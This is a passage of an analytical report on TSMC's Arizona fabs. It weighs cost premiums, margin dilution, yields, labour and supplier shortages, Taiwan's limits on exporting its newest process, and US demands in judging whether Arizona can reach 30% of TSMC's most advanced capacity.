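Morris Chang, who founded TSMC and retired in 2018, is the best-known sceptic. In a 2022 podcast interview, he called the American effort to make more chips at home "a very expensive exercise in futility" and said chips cost about 50% more to make in the United States than in Taiwan. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) links his pessimism to WaferTech, a fab that TSMC and three customers set up in Washington state in 1996. Nearly every cost there exceeded the estimates, operations took four years to settle, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20% to 25% below Taiwan's. In December 2022, however, Chang said the company was far better prepared for Arizona.

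Later estimates of the premium are much lower. In 2025 TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, put the cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at less than 10% above Taiwan's. It reasoned that equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, makes up more than two-thirds of a wafer's cost, and labour less than 2%. The same year AMD's Lisa Su said that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5% and 20% more. Her figure is for the price AMD pays, which need not rise by as much as TSMC's costs.

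TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) estimates that constructing a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. This may still be compatible with a premium of 10% per wafer, because much of a fab's cost is in its tools. For example, if a fab in Taiwan costs 100 units, 20 for the building and 80 for the tools, then a building that costs four times as much in Arizona makes the whole fab 60% more expensive, assuming the tools cost the same. But if TSMC writes off tools over five years and buildings over 20, its yearly depreciation rises only from 17 units to 20, or 18%. Since depreciation is only part of a wafer's cost, the more expensive building would raise the cost per wafer by less than 18%.

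TSMC publishes a different measure, margin dilution, which is how many percentage points its costlier overseas fabs take off its gross margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs. In April 2025 Wendell Huang forecast dilution of 2 to 3 points a year at first, widening to 3 to 4 points later in a five-year period. According to MarketBeat, he attributed the widening to inflation and possible tariff-related costs. He repeated the same ranges in July 2026.

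So far TSMC has absorbed this easily. Its gross margin rose from 58.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, while the first Arizona fab was ramping up. Without the overseas fabs it might have been about 70%. In July 2026 Huang also expected the N2 ramp in Taiwan to lower the margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year, so the overseas fabs reduce it by about as much as one new node does.

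Overseas wafers are more expensive to make at present than the dilution figure suggests. Dilution is roughly the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the gap between their margin and Taiwan's. If those fabs bring in 10% of revenue and lower the total margin by 2.5 points, the gap is 25 points. A wafer that sells for 100 units and costs 30 to make in Taiwan would then cost 55 abroad, or 83% more. That is higher than Chang's estimate. However, the 10% is only an assumption, the overseas fabs include one in Japan, and new fabs have start-up costs that should shrink.

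Huang's original five-year forecast also ends around 2030, when Arizona will have barely begun to make N2, so it does not cover the finished plan. If the 25-point gap persisted and Arizona brought in 30% of TSMC's revenue, it would dilute the company's gross margin by 7.5 points. With TechInsights' premium, the dilution would be less than one point. Even a 7.5-point dilution would leave gross margin above 60% at current prices, so cost alone is unlikely to stop TSMC. Cost would matter more if the current chip shortage ended and prices fell.

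The federal tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025, covered only projects that began construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab four weeks before that deadline. Without an extension, the sixth fab and the fabs TSMC added in July would cost considerably more.

### Yields and profits at the first fab

The first fab has done better than many sceptics expected. Patel and colleagues report that Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC Arizona, said in October 2024 that the fab's early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. But they also point out that TSMC had been making 4nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years by then, and that Arizona's early products were small. A defect ruins one chip, so a wafer of small chips loses less of its area to each defect than a wafer of large AI processors. The result is good evidence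 that TSMC can copy a mature process to Phoenix, and weaker evidence that it can do the same with N2.

TSMC's Arizona fab earned NT$16.14 billion, or about $514 million, in its first full year of mass production, according to *TSMC Arizona Project Turns Profit Amid Water and Labour Hurdles*. Impure gas from a supplier's plant forced TSMC to scrap wafers, and the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million in the third quarter of 2025. Those two quarters account for only about 28% of the annual profit, so the fab must have recovered quickly.

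A subsidiary's profit is an imperfect measure of its costs, because it also depends on government incentives and on the prices the parent sets for the subsidiary's wafers. Still, a profit is hard to reconcile with the idea that American fabs are bound to lose money.

### Workers, permits and suppliers

In April 2025 Wei said a labour shortage in Arizona and missing permits were holding back the third fab. Two months later he said he had told President Trump that completing the expansion in five years would be "very, very difficult" because of a lack of skilled workers, according to Fortune (2025).

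Permits look like less of a problem than before, since TSMC has started work on the third, fourth and fifth fabs. Permits still take about twice as long as in Taiwan, where the law limits how long officials may spend on some approvals. The labour shortage has eased less. In July 2026 Huang told Lee and Blanchard of Reuters that TSMC was "very happy" with its progress in Arizona, but named a shortage of construction workers among the remaining challenges.

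The lack of local suppliers is a problem that is slower to solve. TSMC's Cliff Hou has credited the company's success to a "one-hour semiconductor ecosystem" in Taiwan, where its fabs can get anything they need within an hour. At the end of 2025, most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers still had no plants in Arizona, and Patel and colleagues argue that this limits how large the site can grow. The gas incident is an example of what can go wrong, since TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company in Phoenix.

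More suppliers are coming. Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) reports that Taiwanese companies plan to invest a further $20 billion in the United States, mainly in semiconductors, their supply chains and AI servers. Only some of that money will go to materials suppliers, and new chemical or gas plants need time to qualify their products. TSMC also plans a research and development centre in Arizona with about 1,000 engineers. Wei said its first purpose was to let the Arizona fabs operate independently, which should reduce their need for engineers from Taiwan.

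These problems don't make 30% impossible, and most of them should ease as the site grows. But TSMC keeps adding capacity in Taiwan while it waits for workers or permits in Arizona, so each delay makes the 30% share harder to reach.

### Taiwan's limits on investment abroad

Taiwan's government already reviewed companies' investments abroad when TSMC announced the $165 billion plan. Kuo Jyh-huei, then the economy minister, put the chance of approval at 99.9% (Taipei Times, 2025). In April 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's review powers by amending the Statute for Industrial Innovation. Companies now need advance approval for large or sensitive investments abroad, and the government can refuse or attach conditions if a project threatens national security or economic development.

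The required lag between TSMC's foreign fabs and its newest process in Taiwan comes from officials' statements about how they will use the amendment, which is often described as a ban on exporting that process. Premier Cho Jung-tai spoke of "N-1", under which foreign fabs must stay at least one generation behind. By the end of 2025, officials at the National Science and Technology Council were describing a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires two generations.

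The effect on the 30% depends on how officials count. TSMC calls A14 a full node beyond N2, and A16 falls between them.

- Under N-1, Arizona could make N2 by 2028 at the latest, when A14 is due to enter production in Taiwan. This fits the third fab's schedule.
- Under N-2 with A16 as a separate generation, A14 would also free N2 for export in 2028, but A16 would have to wait for the generation after A14.
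- Under N-2 with only full nodes counted, even N2 would have to wait for A14's successor. Full nodes have been arriving about three years apart, which suggests 2031.

The last version would leave the third fab idle or restrict it to N3 for perhaps two years. It seems unlikely that the government intends this. TSMC is installing N3 tools in the second fab for production in 2027, when N2 will be the newest full node in Taiwan, and that production would break the same rule unless the project has an exemption.

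Arizona can lag behind Taiwan and still reach 30%, because the goal counts N2 and all later nodes together. But if Arizona has none of the newest node, it needs more than 30% of the older ones. For example, if Taiwan has capacity for 200,000 wafers a month of N2 and A16, 150,000 of A14 and 50,000 of A14's successor, Arizona needs about 171,000 for a 30% share. If the rules allow Arizona to make only N2 and A16, it must have 46% of TSMC's capacity for those two nodes. If they also allow A14, it needs 33% of the capacity for the three.

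Producing A14 (1.4nm) chips in Phoenix is therefore important for the goal. In October 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* relayed a report that Arizona would probably stop at 1.6nm while 1.4nm production stayed centred in Taiwan. TSMC has since put A14 on the Arizona roadmap. Taiwan's government does not seem to object to the overall scale. After the July 2026 pledge, Cabinet spokesperson Michelle Lee said that TSMC's 13 planned plants in Taiwan would help keep most of its capacity and its most advanced technology there, according to Focus Taiwan. Taiwan would still have most of the capacity if Arizona reached 30%.

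### Washington's larger targets

US officials have asked for much more than 30%, though usually as a share of something other than TSMC's most advanced capacity. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed a "50-50 split" in chip production between the US and Taiwan. He also wanted to raise the American share of world chip output from 2% to 40%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Pulls Arizona Third Fab to 2027* (2025). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that the negotiators had not discussed a 50% condition and that Taiwan would not agree to one, as Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025) reported.

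The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal in January 2026 that cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide up to $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). Lutnick added the two together and spoke of $500 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) also describes the guarantees as "additional Taiwan investment", but a guarantee only makes it easier for companies to borrow.

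The most useful part of the deal for TSMC was probably its treatment of chip tariffs. In January, the Commerce Department said a company building fabs in the United States could import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity without paying those tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times the new capacity after completion. Because American capacity exempts some imports from Taiwan, TSMC has a reason to keep building in Arizona even when wafers would be cheaper to make in Taiwan.

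After the deal, US and Taiwanese officials still disagreed about the United States' future share of chip production. Lutnick said he wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, and that tariffs would probably rise to 100% otherwise, according to *Taiwan Rejects Shifting 40% of Chip Capacity to US*. Cheng ruled out moving Taiwan's science parks and expected the island's capacity to stay far larger than its investment in any other country. In July 2026 Trump predicted that the United States would make 40% to 60% of the world's chips by the end of his term. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

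The Taiwanese officials are clearly right about the date. By January 2029, the third fab will at best have just started making N2, and no tariff can speed up a fab by several years. Kung's reply is also consistent with Wei's goal, since 30% in Arizona is well short of parity.

### Forecasts of the American share

Published forecasts vary widely, largely because they measure different things, and the two below cannot be compared with Wei's 30%. In March 2025 TrendForce expected the United States to have 6% of TSMC's total output by 2035, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025). That total includes large amounts of older chips that TSMC has no plans to make in Arizona. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for 2030, but it covers all manufacturers,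 so Intel and Samsung fabs count towards the American share.

In January 2026, Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, estimated that less than 15% of TSMC's advanced processes would be in the United States when Trump's term ends. He doubted that even the third fab would be in mass production by then. His forecast is plausible, but it ends several years before the six-fab plan could be complete.

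Taiwan's economy ministry, under Kung, made the most useful forecast. It expected production below 5nm to be split 85% to 15% between Taiwan and the United States in 2030, and 80% to 20% in 2036, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). Each year's shares add up to 100%, so the forecast apparently leaves out other countries and chipmakers. Kung said 3nm production at TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, would add only one or two percentage points to the overseas share.

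The ministry's 20% does not directly contradict Wei's 30%, because the ministry's category includes N3 and Wei's goal does not. For a rough conversion, suppose that in 2036 TSMC has 500,000 wafers a month of N2-and-later capacity and 200,000 of N3. The American 20% is then 140,000 wafers. Subtracting 25,000 for the N3 fab in Arizona leaves 115,000, which is 23% of the N2-and-later total. To reach 30%, the United States would need about 25% of all capacity below 5nm.

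The ministry seems to have expected Arizona to still be short of the goal in 2036. But it made the forecast before TSMC added $100 billion in July. Two more fabs of 25,000 wafers each would bring the share in this example to exactly 30%. The ministry also had a political reason to choose a low number, since it was trying to reassure people in Taiwan that the industry was not leaving.

### What a downturn would do

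Wei ties the Arizona schedule to customer demand. In July 2026 he expected demand to be very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", but was not sure whether it would dip before then. The goal also depends on the fifth and later Arizona fabs, which would mostly open after the period his forecast covers.

TSMC checks its customers' forecasts. Wei said on the same call that each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. According to TSMC's transcript, the company checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. These checks should catch some double ordering, but they are less helpful for a fab that will open in 2031, since Wei also said it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up.

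A downturn would not necessarily lower Arizona's share, because TSMC could cut planned capacity in either Arizona or Taiwan. The earlier example assumed six N2-and-later fabs in Arizona and 350,000 wafers a month in Taiwan. If TSMC equipped only four of the six fabs, Arizona's share would fall from 30% to 22%. If it equipped all six but stopped at 260,000 wafers a month in Taiwan, the share would rise to 37%.

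Arizona looks more exposed because its later fabs come at the end of the building programme, when they are easiest to postpone, and its wafers cost more. TSMC could also finish a building and leave it without tools, as it did for more than a year with the second fab. This would delay the fab without formally cancelling it, and would save most of the money, since tools are most of a fab's cost.

The main counterargument is that the Arizona project also depends on governments, not just chip buyers. Patel and colleagues argue that the real customers for TSMC's overseas fabs are governments that want to reduce their geopolitical risk. If so, tariffs and political pressure could keep construction going through a slump that would stop an ordinary commercial project. But the US government would have to keep up that pressure into the 2030s, after Trump has left office, and American companies would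 still have to buy the wafers.
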